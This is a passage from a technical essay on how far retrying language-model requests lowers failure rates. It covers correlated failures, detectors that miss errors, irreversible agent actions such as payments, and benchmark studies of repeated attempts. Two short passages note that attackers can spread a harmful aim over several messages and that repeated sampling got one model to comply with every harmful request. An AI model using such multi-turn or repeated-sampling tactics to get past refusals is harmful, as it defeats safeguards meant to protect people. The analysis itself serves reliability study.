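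A restart doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has moved half the money and restarts in a new context with no record of that transfer, it may move the money again. An agent that sends emails or places orders often has no equivalent of Gray's transactions, so the harness needs a reliable log of completed actions.

If sampling is the only source of variation, a modeller can use one value of p(x) for each request. In long conversations, p(x) must also depend on the conversation's length so far and its content, so developers should measure it at the lengths that occur in real use. They should also estimate it separately for retries in the same context and retries in a fresh one. The fresh-context estimate should include failures caused by the restart, such as forgotten requirements and repeated actions.

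*A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that attackers can hide a harmful aim by spreading it over several messages. Because attackers choose how long a conversation lasts, the relevant failure rate for hostile users is the highest rate at any length the service allows, not the rate at the average length.

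## How far can retrying lower the chance of a failure?

Once developers have estimated p(x) for a representative set of requests, they can calculate how much another attempt would lower the chance of failure. If the attempts at request x are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is p(x)^k. When p(x) is 0.4, two attempts both fail 16 per cent of the time, and five attempts all fail about 1 per cent of the time.

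A service receives many different requests, so the modeller has to average over them. The chance that k attempts at a random request all fail is E[p(x)^k], where E[…] is the average over all requests, weighted by how often each arrives.

The chance that all k attempts fail is the average of p(x)^k over requests. Whenever p(x) varies, this is higher than the average failure rate raised to the power k. For example, one request might never fail and another, equally common, might fail 20 per cent of the time. Two attempts both fail 0 per cent of the time on the first request and 4 per cent on the second, which averages 2 per cent. Squaring the average failure rate of 10 per cent gives only 1 per cent.

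The same happens for any k above 1, because the curve of p^k bends upwards. E[p(x)^k] is therefore at least (E[p(x)])^k, and the two are equal only if p(x) is the same for every request. For two attempts, the gap is exactly the variance of p(x), the average squared distance from its mean:

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

In the example both requests lie 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01, which is the missing 1 per cent.

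The second-failure probability, the chance that a second attempt fails after the first has failed, is E[p²] divided by E[p]. Here it is 20 per cent, twice the average failure rate, because every failure comes from the harder request. In general, a request that has just failed is likely to be harder than a new one.

Engineers sometimes use an average failure rate as a cautious substitute for one that varies. If a task needs two successes in a row on the same request, the chance of success is 81 per cent when every request fails 10 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent when a tenth of requests always fail and the rest never do. Using the average is therefore cautious in this case, but with retries it underestimates the chance that every attempt fails.

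The attempts are independent only if x includes everything that stays the same between attempts. If the bank's database is down for an hour, every attempt in that hour fails whatever the seed, so the modeller should treat a request during the outage as a separate input with a p(x) of 1. tianpan.co's *The Rerun Antipattern*, a blog post on debugging, gives less obvious examples of faults that a new seed doesn't change, such as a tool that returns old data because its cache expires too late, or a search index with a gap for certain dates.

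### The same formula in 1985

The same formula appears in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), which studies systems that run several programs, each written by a separate team to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible teams whose program would fail on input x. If a customer picks two teams at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives the formula above with θ in place of p. For a language model, each new seed corresponds to a new team.

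Eckhardt and Lee showed that versions written by separate teams fail independently only if θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, is the same for practically every input. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 25 per cent expected from independent tosses, because they share the condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

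A difference of one percentage point hardly matters, but the effect can be large when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution that they thought reasonable for redundant software. In it, no team's program fails on about 99 per cent of inputs, and between 1 and 10 per cent of teams' programs fail on each of the rest. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail 4 times in 100 million. Averaging θ² over the distribution, where θ is the proportion of programs that fail on an input, gives 6 in a million, about 145 times as often. A second attempt would then lower the failure rate by a factor of about 34, while a modeller who assumed independence would predict a factor of about 5,000.

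In that example, at most a tenth of the teams fail on any input, so a second attempt nearly always succeeds. The independence assumption is still badly wrong, because its accuracy depends on how much θ(x) varies relative to its average. The distribution was hypothetical, but a recent experiment also found large departures from independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 cases in which at least two failed together, against about 115 expected under independence.

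### Three services with the same failure rate

Suppose three services each fail on 10 per cent of first attempts, and something reliably notices every failure. The table shows how often all the attempts fail:

| Service | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 10% of the time | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| A tenth of requests always fail, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
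| 5% of requests always fail, the rest 5.26% of the time | 10% | 5.26% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

The mixed service, in which some requests always fail and the others fail occasionally, is probably the most realistic of the three. Out of 10,000 requests, 500 always fail. The other 9,500 fail 5.26 per cent of the time, which adds about 500 failures on the first attempt. On the second attempt, the 500 persistent failures recur but only about 26 of the others fail again, leaving 526. A third attempt lowers the total to about 501, and further attempts cannot bring it below 500.

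The first retry therefore lowers the chance of a failure by a factor of 1.9, and all later retries together lower it by only about another 5 per cent. Retrying can't lower it below a floor, which is the share of requests with a p(x) of exactly 1. Eckhardt and Lee also found a floor for systems that take a majority vote among several programs, but that floor is higher because the vote can also be wrong on inputs that only some of the programs get wrong.

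Developers who know only the 10 per cent failure rate can't tell which row applies to them. The simplest way to find out is to rerun a sample of failed requests, each with a new seed. If 10 per cent fail again, the failures look independent, and if 53 per cent do, the service resembles the mixed one. The sample has to include failures that the normal checks missed, since the easiest failures to notice may not be typical.

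### Failure probabilities that vary smoothly

Real requests are unlikely to fall into two groups. Modellers often use a two-parameter beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, to describe a probability that varies from case to case. Nicola and Goyal (1990) proposed this approach for programs that tend to fail together, in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*.

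It is convenient to describe the distribution by its mean, m, and the sum of its two parameters, s, which sets the spread. A large s means that all requests are about equally hard. A small s means that most requests either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. The variance is m(1 − m)/(s + 1), and the second-failure probability works out as

(sm + 1)/(s + 1)

For an average failure rate of 10 per cent, the chance that a retry fails after a first failure is 10.9 per cent when s is 99, which is close to independence. It rises to 55 per cent when s is 1 and 92 per cent when s is 0.1.

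With m at 0.1 and s at 1, about 62 per cent of requests fail less than 1 per cent of the time, while between 1 and 2 per cent of requests fail more than 90 per cent of the time. After j failed attempts, the chance that the next one also fails is (sm + j)/(s + j). This starts at 10 per cent for a new request and rises to 55, 70, 77.5 and 82 per cent. Multiplying these together gives the chance that every attempt fails:

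- two attempts: 5.5 per cent
- three attempts: 3.85 per cent
- five attempts: 2.4 per cent

If attempts were independent, the chance that five in a row all fail would be 0.001 per cent. But each failure is evidence that the request is hard, so each further attempt helps less than the one before. With this effect included, the chance that all attempts fail would be 1.3 per cent after ten attempts and still 0.17 per cent after a hundred.

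This distribution has no floor, because no request in it has a p(x) of exactly 1. If some of a service's requests really do fail every time, a beta distribution that matches the first two attempts will be too optimistic about later ones. The second-failure probability does not settle the matter. Here are three services that all have a failure rate of 10 per cent and a second-failure probability of 55 per cent:

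| Service | 2 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 18.2% of requests fail 55% of the time, the rest never | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| Beta distribution with s = 1 | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| 5.3% of requests always fail, the rest 5% of the time | 5.5% | 5.3% |

An operator who tested only pairs of attempts could not distinguish these services, although one fails almost six times as often as another after five attempts. Models of parts that break down together have the same problem. In *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a set of models all had the same dependence between any two parts, but in a system of 30 parts under the most severe conditions, the average number that broke down at the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. The failure rate after five attempts should therefore be measured directly, in tests that make all five.

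### When a failure goes unnoticed

The assistant can retry only if a failure is detected. Suppose the bank adds a detector that checks each of the assistant's answers before the customer sees it. The detector rejects 80 per cent of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. After a rejection, the assistant tries again. If the detector rejects the last permitted attempt, the assistant says it can't help and passes the customer to a member of staff, which is a safe stop.

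Each request can now end in a right answer, a safe stop or an accepted error, which is a wrong answer that reaches the customer. With a failure rate of 10 per cent and a single attempt, 90 per cent of requests end in a right answer, 8 per cent in a safe stop and 2 per cent in an accepted error.

If every request has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each attempt, one retry is well worth making. Nine-tenths of the 8 per cent of requests that would have stopped safely now get a right answer. Accepted errors rise only from 2 per cent to 2.16 per cent, and they stay below 2.2 per cent however many attempts the bank allows.

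If a tenth of requests fail on every attempt, retrying them produces no right answers and only gives the detector more chances to miss the error. The detector misses a wrong answer in 20 per cent of checks. If its misses are independent, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer rises to 36 per cent with up to two attempts (1 − 0.8²) and 67 per cent with up to five (1 − 0.8⁵). Accepted errors therefore rise from 2 per cent of all requests with one attempt to 3.6 per cent with up to two and 6.7 per cent with up to five. Without retries, the extra errors would have been safe stops.

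| Service | Errors accepted, 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 10% of the time | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 5% always fail, the rest 5.26% of the time | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| A tenth always fail, the rest never | 2.0% | 3.6% | 6.7% |

The mixed service shows why the number of retries matters. Out of 10,000 requests, the detector rejects 800 first answers, and half of these are for requests that always fail. A second attempt yields about 379 right answers and 84 accepted errors, which most operators would probably accept. The detector rejects the remaining 337 answers, of which 320 are for requests that always fail. A third attempt therefore yields about 16 right answers and 64 accepted errors, or four errors for every right answer.

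The number of attempts to allow therefore depends on how much worse an accepted error is than a safe stop. If the two were equally bad, every retry would be worthwhile. If an accepted error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, even the first retry does more harm than good for the mixed service, because 84 errors outweigh 379 right answers.

Gray defined availability as doing the right thing in time and reliability as not doing the wrong thing. With a detector like this one, retries improve availability but can't improve reliability, because the 2 per cent of errors that got past the first check have already reached the customer. A risk model for wrong answers should therefore attribute the whole fivefold reduction to the detector. The retry should be credited with the fall in safe stops, which matters if the model covers unanswered requests.

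Some systems cannot stop safely, so a retry may be worth a greater risk of a wrong output. Eckhardt and Lee accepted that a detected failure may be less serious than an undetected one, since something else can take control. But for critical functions such as those in flight control, they counted both kinds of failure alike, cautiously assuming that nothing else could cope with the loss.

### When the detector repeats its mistakes

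The figures for persistent failures assume that the detector makes an independent decision on each attempt. A fixed rule doesn't. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer five times, a rule that rejected it once will reject it every time, and accepted errors stay at 2 per cent. Decisions are closer to independent when the detector is a language model with random sampling, or when the assistant words its wrong answer differently on each attempt. Operators can make it less likely that a wrong answer is rejected once and accepted later by having the harness remember rejected answers and refuse repeats, though this works only when the harness can recognise the same answer in different words.

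The detector may also do worst on the requests that the assistant gets wrong. The same problem arose with the recovery block, in which a program runs, an acceptance test checks its output, and a second program takes over if the test rejects it. *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1990) analysed the reliability and safety of a recovery block with two programs and one test. *Modeling Correlation in Software Recovery Blocks* (Tomek, 1993) notes that critics objected that such models assumed independence. It attributes correlation between software modules to shared parts of the specification or to inherently hard problems. Either cause could make an assistant and its detector fail on the same requests. If both rely on the same outdated list of interest rates, the detector will approve every answer that is wrong because of the list.

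Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to a model that produces work and another that checks it. Let t(x) be the chance that the detector misses a wrong answer to request x. The chance that a single attempt produces an accepted error is then

E[p × t] = E[p] × E[t] + Cov(p, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the detector tends to miss a larger share of errors on requests where the assistant errs more often. Suppose half of the requests are easy, and on those the assistant errs 2 per cent of the time and the detector misses 5 per cent of the errors. On the hard half, the assistant errs 18 per cent of the time and the detector misses 35 per cent. The averages are still 10 and 20 per cent, but accepted errors occur on 3.2 per cent of all requests, not the 2 per cent given by multiplying the averages.

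A developer who tested this detector on planted errors, spread evenly over the requests, would measure a miss rate of 20 per cent. The rate on the assistant's own errors is 32 per cent, because most of those errors come from hard requests. Ghanem proposes the ratio of these two rates, here 1.6, as a measure of how far the checker's failures depend on the producer's, where a ratio of 1 means they are independent.

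Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when the same model both writes and checks the output, because a mistake that seems plausible to the model when writing will probably also seem plausible when checking. This is a hypothesis, although Ghanem cites work in which models acting as judges recognised and favoured their own text. Ghanem also argues that conventional software checks and formal proofs can restore independence for the types of fault they cover. A rule that compares a transfer with the account balance isn't affected by how plausible the assistant's mistake looks, but it can't detect whether the customer wanted the transfer.

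### Saved damage

A retry also needs an uncorrupted state to start from, and a system can reset a program only to a state it saved earlier. If the system saved that state after the fault had corrupted it, the retry starts with the same corruption.

In experiments around 2000, researchers measured how often this happens. They inserted programming errors into three ordinary programs and collected 400 runs of each that crashed or finished with a wrong result. They compared each program's own recovery method with a general-purpose tool that saves the program's entire memory before each output the user can see.

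| Program | Corrupted state saved by its own method | By the general tool | Wrong result, no error detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editor (nvi) | 19% | 41% | 9% |
| Database (Postgres) | 1% | 34% | 6% |
| Spreadsheet (oleo) | 1% | 27% | 22% |

The researchers chose the errors, so the percentages may not hold for faults that arise naturally. The gap between the methods is still large and has a clear cause. The database saves only completed transactions, and the spreadsheet saves only when the user asks, so both usually have a copy from before the fault occurred. The general tool saves more, and more often, so it has more chances to save the damage.

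Saving less often can cause problems too. Suppose a program tosses a virtual coin, displays "heads", crashes, restarts from the beginning, and then displays "tails". No correct run would show both. To prevent this, a recovery tool must save the result of the toss before the user sees it. But if that result led to the crash, the program will crash again when it resumes with the saved result.

A harness is in the same position with a language model's sampled text. It can discard an answer and draw another until the customer has seen it, after which the conversation has to continue from that answer. Many assistants display text as the model produces it. Customers like this, but they may have read half of a wrong answer before any detector has checked the whole. A bank that wants the full benefit of retries has to hold the answer back until the check is complete.

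Failed attempts left in the conversation history can also make a retry more likely to fail, as with the agent that kept repeating its edit. The harness should therefore restore the history to its state before the first attempt.

Retrying helps less when a failed attempt can leave damage that makes the next one certain to fail. If a failure leaves such damage with probability c, two attempts both fail with probability c × E[p] + (1 − c) × E[p²]. If every request fails 10 per cent of the time and a third of failures leave such damage, both attempts fail 4 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if the system restarts cleanly before the retry.

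### Actions that a retry can't undo

An assistant that moves money can do harm even on an attempt that a detector later rejects. Suppose a bank's assistant makes each payment before a perfect detector checks whether it was right. The bank handles 10,000 requests and allows up to five attempts at each.

- If every request fails 10 per cent of the time, the first attempts make 1,000 wrong payments and the retries add about 111.
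- If 1,000 of the requests always fail, each of them produces a wrong payment on all five attempts, which makes 5,000.

By the formula, five attempts leave far fewer failed requests than one in the first case, and no more in the second. But the number of wrong payments goes up in both cases, because each attempt acts before it is checked. The remedy is to have the assistant draft the payment, the detector check the draft, and ordinary software carry out only accepted drafts. Rejected drafts then only cause delay. Gray's transactions can't replace this process, because they can't recall money that has reached another bank.

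Retries can also repeat an action that had already succeeded, such as a payment whose confirmation was lost. Tandem's systems dealt with this by numbering messages. When a backup process received a request whose number it had already handled, it resent the earlier reply without repeating the work.

Language models make the numbering slightly harder. A second attempt with a new seed may describe the same payment differently, for instance with another reference text, so software that compares the two instructions could treat them as separate payments. The number should therefore come from the customer's original request, and the harness should attach it to every attempt at that request.

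For some actions neither method is enough. If the assistant mistakenly emails a customer that the bank has refused her loan, it can send a correction, but she will already have read the first email. The chance of sending a wrong email on the first attempt is the chance that the assistant writes one multiplied by the chance that the detector misses it. Allowing a second attempt does not lower this chance.

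## How many language-model errors disappear on another attempt?

Applying the retry formula requires knowing how much the failure probability p(x) varies between requests. Researchers have studied this by giving one model the same task between 2 and 10,000 times. The most direct test is in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), in which an agent tried to correct real bugs in Python programs. It failed on 181 of 449 first attempts (40 per cent), and a plain retry succeeded in 29.8 per cent of those cases. After two attempts, 28 per cent of all cases remained unsolved, compared with the 16 per cent expected if the attempts had been independent.

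### Up to 10,000 attempts at one problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an early large experiment, drew up to 10,000 independent answers to each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one was right. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and it equals 1 − E[p(x)^k].

| Model | Task | Attempts | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one |
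|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | real software issues | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| Pythia-160M | maths problems | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| Gemma-2B | competitive programming | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Eight Pythia models | competitive programming | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Pythia-160M, a very small model, got only 0.27 per cent of its answers to maths problems right. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved practically every one with 10,000 attempts at each, but 43 per cent remained unsolved. None of the Pythia models solved any programming problems, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

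A failure is persistent for practical purposes if a customer would need a million attempts to get a right answer, even though in theory sampling gives every possible text some chance of appearing, so the failure probability p(x) is never exactly 1.

A right answer is also useful only if something can identify it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct found at least one right answer to 82.9 per cent of a set of maths problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4 per cent in 10,000. When the researchers chose one answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent over the same increase in attempts. This is less of a problem for programs and formal proofs, because unit tests and proof checkers can recognise correct ones.

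### Why the gains tail off slowly

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a hundred times as many attempts, the share of problems it left unsolved fell from 17.1 to 1.6 per cent, a factor of 11. That is close to 10, the square root of 100, so halving the unsolved share takes about four times as many attempts. Many of Brown and colleagues' results roughly followed this type of curve, called a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found it puzzling that the average failure rate across problems falls as a power law in the number of attempts. If a model fails problem x with probability p(x) on each attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts is p(x)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. They checked this on 128 maths problems with the Pythia models and on 159 harmful requests with several commercial models,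 and the failure rate on each problem or request did fall exponentially.

The power law comes from mixing problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time, a second 1 per cent and a third 0.1 per cent. The average chance that a problem is still unsolved is 75 per cent after 10 attempts, 42 per cent after 100 and 12 per cent after 1,000. Ten attempts are often enough to solve the easiest problem, but the hardest needs about a thousand.

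Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−b) for large k if the density of problems near q = 0 is proportional to q^(b−1), where q is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. The converse also holds under mild conditions. The beta distribution has this property, and the example in the last section, with an average failure rate of 10 per cent and s equal to 1, has an exponent b of 0.9. Ten times as many attempts should therefore cut its unsolved share by a factor of about 8, which is roughly what happened between 10 and 100 attempts.

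One model did not fit the pattern. Attackers with many attempts got Llama 3 8B Instruct to comply with every harmful request within their budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests and the curve fell faster than any power law. (For an attacker, a refusal is the failure that a retry cures.)

The tail is also the hardest part to measure. If a model fails all 32 attempts at a problem, its true chance of success could still be as high as 9 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fitted a distribution to all the problems together, including the number with no successes, instead of estimating each success rate separately. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method estimated the exponent as accurately as the usual method with 100 to 10,000 times less computing. It depends on the chosen family of distributions being roughly right, though it still did well when the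 family was somewhat wrong.

### Consistent error and varying error

A different way to study repeated attempts is to ask how much of a model's error is the same every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave each question or task at least 30 times to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. They then split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

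Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, they recorded which unit tests the model's code passed. Suppose a test fails in 70 per cent of runs. The error is 0.7, the squared bias is 0.7², or 0.49, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. For a failure probability p, the split is always p² plus p(1 − p). Summed over all the tests, the share due to variance is

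1 − E[p²]/E[p]

which is one minus the second-failure probability. For software tasks, then, error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh run passes a test that the previous run failed, which is what a modeller needs for a single retry.

The match is looser for multiple-choice questions. Suppose A is the right answer and a model picks B, C and D equally often but never A. By the Brier score, one of the measures in the study, a third of this error is variance, because variance includes switching from one wrong answer to another. But p(x) is 1, so retrying will not help.

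The multiple-choice results also include variation caused by changing the input, whereas resending a request changes only the seed. Hägele and colleagues put 10 different sets of worked examples in front of each question and sampled three answers for each set.

A large bias also does not mean that an error is persistent. The unit test that fails 70 per cent of the time has more than twice as much squared bias as variance, yet ten fresh runs would all fail it only 3 per cent of the time. Averaging the answers does not remove bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Retrying with a good detector is more powerful than averaging because it needs only one right answer.

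### Long tasks, hard tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that, in nearly all their settings, the share of error that varied between attempts grew with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same question. The longer half of these attempts were much more inconsistent than the shorter half, with almost the same accuracy. Instructing a model to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced inconsistency in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

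The effect of model size was less uniform. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors on every group of questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more varied ("more incoherent") on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy and did not hold for the Llama 3 family. On those questions, the larger models had eliminated consistent errors faster than varying ones, so a retry should correct a larger share of their failures.

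Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks can support only part of that conclusion, because each had a well-defined right answer and the researchers believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect the consistent part of the error to dominate as models improve. Retries would not fix these errors, because every attempt would pursue the same wrong goal.

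### Succeeding on every attempt

A customer who uses a bank's assistant once a week for a year cares more about whether it succeeds every time than whether it can succeed at all. τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test from 2024, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all k attempts. In terms of p(x), it is E[(1 − p(x))^k]. Unlike pass@k, it falls as k increases.

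In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once in 10 runs, but only about 36 per cent in all 10. It therefore solved about 42 per cent of the tasks in some runs but not others.

In three runs of each task, the average success rate of the same agent was 57.6 per cent. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved fewer than 1 per cent of them ten times in a row. The variation between tasks thus makes pass^10 far higher than independence predicts, and for the same reason makes pass@10 lower. Other experiments show similar gaps in the benefit of extra attempts:

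| Agent and task | Failed one attempt | Number of attempts | Failed all of them | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair agent, Python bugs | 40% | 2 | 28% | 16% |
| GPT-5 agent, desktop tasks | 42% | 10 | 22% | 0.02% |
| Ten models, chains of coding requests | 33–62% | 8 | 16–40% | 0.01–2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software issues | 84% | 250 | 44% | practically 0 |

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on 280 chains, or sequences, of coding requests. Allowing eight attempts instead of one raised the share of chains completed by 12 to 30 percentage points. If the attempts had been independent, even the weakest model would have completed about 98 per cent of the chains within eight attempts, but none of the ten models completed more than 84 per cent.

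Real models, like the three services in the last section, can have the same average success rate but gain different amounts from a retry. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models three times each on 73 aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Both qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, but qwen3.7-max solved 51 per cent of the tasks in all three runs and gemini-3.5-flash only 42 per cent. These figures imply that a failed run would be followed by another failure 80 to 90 per cent of the time for qwen3.7-max, and 58 to 79 per cent for gemini-3.5-flash. An operator who could use the model only once per emergency would choose qwen3.7-max, while one with time to check and retry might prefer gemini-3.5-flash.

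A pass³ of zero means that an agent failed every task at least once in three runs, so an agent that solved each task in two runs out of three would score zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, reports that 11 of 13 agents had a pass³ of zero on one group of tasks, and concludes that the poor performance persists when agents repeat a task. Only a low pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs, shows that failures persist.

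### Variation that remains at temperature 0

Sampling is only one reason an agent's results vary. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three open models at temperature 0 with arithmetic that did not depend on the batch, which removes random draws and the rounding differences described earlier. Two of the models became more reliable, but the third, a Qwen model, became less so. Its average success rate fell from 32.9 to 29.3 per cent, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 22.2 to 16.6 per cent.

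Even in this mode, all three models solved fewer tasks in three runs out of three than in an average run, probably because the desktop computer doesn't behave identically every time. When the researchers varied cosmetic details of the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three times out of three fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent. In Grottke and Trivedi's terms, these failures resemble Mandelbugs, and a developer who estimates p(x) on a perfectly stable test machine may miss them.

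### When the failed attempt stays in the context

So far the attempts have mostly been fresh ones. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models attempts that are not independent, because the failed one is still in the context. It uses two numbers, the chance of success on a first attempt, p₀, and the chance on any attempt that follows a failure, p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

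If a model succeeds on 60 per cent of first attempts and on 30 per cent of retries after a failure, at least one of three attempts succeeds 80 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent if each retry also had a 60 per cent chance.

The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it doesn't explain why retries do worse. In the experiment with Python bugs, the success rate fell from 60 per cent on the first attempt to 30 per cent on a retry that included nothing from the first. The agent retried only the bugs it had failed to fix, and these were harder on average. To show that including the failed attempt lowers the success rate, an experimenter has to compare retries with and without it on the same failures.

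*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* compared plain retries with retries in which the agent received either the transcript of its failed attempt or a lesson that a model had written from it. It found no harm from this memory, which seemed to help a little. In one version of the analysis, retries with the different forms of memory fixed 5 to 10 percentage points more failures than plain retries, but none of the differences in the main analysis was statistically significant.

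Evidence from other settings is mixed on whether models do better when they can see their earlier attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and identified the exact text of the failed call as the cause. In *A-ProS* (2026), pairs of models worked on programming problems with feedback after each attempt. GPT-5 paired with a DeepSeek model solved 40.4 per cent of the problems when the pair kept the full conversation, and 29.8 per cent when the researchers cleared it before each round.

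A plausible explanation is that the context helps when it contains new information about what went wrong and harms when it contains only the wrong action. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' results support the first half of this. They allowed agents up to five retries after a failure, either with no explanation or with comments from a simulated user who had access to the marking criteria:

| Model | One attempt | Up to 5 retries, no explanation | Up to 5 retries, with comments |
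|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Retries without an explanation fixed only about a sixth of GPT-5's failures and a tenth of Claude's. These rates are lower than one would expect, given that the GPT-5 agent solved 78 per cent of the tasks at least once in ten fresh runs. One possible reason is that retries during a session start from whatever the failed attempt left on the computer. A real user's comments would probably help less than the simulated user's, because real users don't have a marking scheme.

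### Which errors persist

Errors persist most clearly when the model lacks the ability to do the task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models arithmetic problems of different lengths, in decimal and in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. The models attempted each problem 32 times. In 235 of 320 combinations of model, problem type and length, the model solved every problem at least once. These included all 80 combinations for decimal addition. In base 7 multiplication, an average of 40 per cent of the problems remained unsolved.

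First-attempt accuracy poorly predicted how much retries helped. Models that got 5 to 35 per cent of a set of problems right the first time often gained a lot from more attempts. But one model got no long multiplications in base 7 right on its first attempt, and still none after 32 attempts.

Other failures persist because of something particular about the request. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) took word problems that models almost always solve and changed only the numbers. In some problems, a single value caused more than four-fifths of a model's errors. On a recipe problem, 86 per cent of one small maths model's errors occurred when the amount of water was one cup. Such a failure is close to a Bohrbug and would be hard to find with a random sample of requests.

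A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option for every person who ran the test on 28 per cent of the distinct GPQA questions in the study, even though their prompts differed. Some of these errors depended on the order of the options. For those, repeating the question with a new seed would not help, but shuffling the options might, much as a navigation program can get past a Bohrbug by slightly shifting a sensor reading.

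Unclear instructions cause persistent failures too. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the desktop tasks to state exactly what counted as success, GPT-5's success rate on a single attempt rose from 57.6 to 68.1 per cent, more than it had achieved with five unexplained retries. Some seemingly persistent failures are mistakes in the test. Brown and colleagues found that a Llama model could never solve every problem in a school maths set because the answer key was wrong for one of them, and an outside review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Counting these as the model's failures overstates how many of its errors persist across attempts.

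Errors in long procedures vary more between runs. When a model omitted a required step in a failed run of *AeroCopilotBench*, it carried out that step in another run of the same task 44 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The figure was above half for 10 of the 12 models. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer sequences of actions lead to more varied errors. Retrying is a good option when a model can do each step but occasionally misses one, provided the missed step hasn't already caused harm.

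Faults in the service around the model seem to disappear most easily. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, the server answered nine requests with an error message. All nine received a valid answer on the first retry, and eight of those answers were right. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is closer to Gray's experience at Tandem than any measurement of wrong answers is.

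Retries can also make accepted answers less trustworthy. In *RetryRoute* (2026), which tested models that edit images, a retry succeeded only 17 to 53 per cent as often as a first attempt, according to the model that judged the results. A second judge agreed with 84 to 93 per cent of the first judge's approvals of first attempts, but only 51 to 75 per cent of its approvals of retries. These results are for images rather than text, but they fit the calculation for the bank's detector.

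### Newer models

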